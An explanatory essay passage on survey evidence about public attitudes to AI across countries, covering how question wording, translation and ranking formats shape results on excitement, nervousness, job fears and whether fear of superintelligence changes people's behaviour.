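In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published surveys of 37 countries within a week of each other that seemed to disagree. Pew's headline was about job losses, while Gallup headlined its report *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries.

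Both can be right, since someone may expect AI to destroy jobs and still feel good about it, perhaps because she thinks her own job is safe or hopes for better medicine. The lists of countries may also differ.

The wording of a poll is especially important when people have mixed feelings. Ipsos asks separately whether AI makes people excited and whether it makes them nervous. In India 79% were excited and 63% nervous, according to Ipsos (2026), so at least 42% were both. In Thailand the overlap was at least 38%. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that the same people often feel both emotions. A poll that asked only about nervousness would find Indians slightly more nervous than Britons, 62% of whom were nervous according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. But only 29% of Britons were excited, compared with 79% of Indians.

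Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Some questions in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others were about machines that could take over every occupation. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that the researchers' combined forecast gave the first an even chance by 2047 and the second only by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because jobs consist of tasks.

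These effects make any single percentage unreliable, but they distort comparisons less when everyone answers the same question. A leading question that added 10 points everywhere would not change the gap between China and the United States. Some people also pick the first answer they see, which a pollster can measure by reversing the list for half the sample, but this is very unlikely to create a 47-point gap between two countries.

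Translation is a more serious difficulty, because "nervous" may be a stronger word in one language than in another. People in some countries also agree more readily with whatever a pollster says. These differences might partly explain why so many Indians said they were both excited and nervous, but they wouldn't explain why few Indians chose concern when Pew asked people whether they were more concerned, more excited or equally both.

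Dreksler and colleagues complain that the field has few good tracking studies, which repeat a question for years without changing it. Their review draws on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, which suggests that pollsters tend to write new questions rather than reuse old ones.

### Fear that changes little

People may sincerely fear something but rarely think about it. A strict measure of salience would use an open-ended question that names no specific problems, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?"

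AI ranks higher as a concern when the question names the issues. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). Only 6% of American voters placed AI in their top two issues in June 2026, but they were limited to two choices, and Public First asked about the coming years, when even people who aren't bothered by AI now may expect it to matter.

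Newer polls confirm that people are gloomier about jobs in general than about their own. In Pew's June survey, 71% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Yet *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. Both answers could be correct, so the gap need not be a sign of denial. If AI eliminated a quarter of all jobs, the 71% would be right, and about a quarter of workers would be right to worry.

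Fear doesn't seem to stop people from using AI. In Coelho's study, the correlation between fear of the singularity and use of AI was only −0.11. With 159 people, that could easily be chance, and even the strongest plausible correlation, about −0.27, is modest. In the Ipsos survey, most people in every Asia-Pacific market covered, from 52% in Australia to 79% in China, use AI tools they do not always trust. Distrust is milder than fear of extinction, though, and may simply come from having seen a chatbot make something up.

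People can seriously fear superintelligence and still use chatbots, because one person who gives them up does almost nothing to prevent it and loses help with tasks such as writing emails. People who worry about climate change drive to work for much the same reason. A better test of how serious the fear is would be what people do when their choice could make a difference or requires a sacrifice. The record on that is mixed. Coxon gave up his shares, while about 300 people joined the London march.

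Researchers also know little about behaviour because they seldom ask about it. Dreksler and colleagues found that the vast majority of survey questions on AI are about what people think, and few are about what they feel or do. Pollsters could ask frightened people whether they have written to a politician, given money or changed career, but they would need to interpret the answers carefully. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% still has good reason to pay into her pension, because by her own estimate there is a 90% chance that she will need it.
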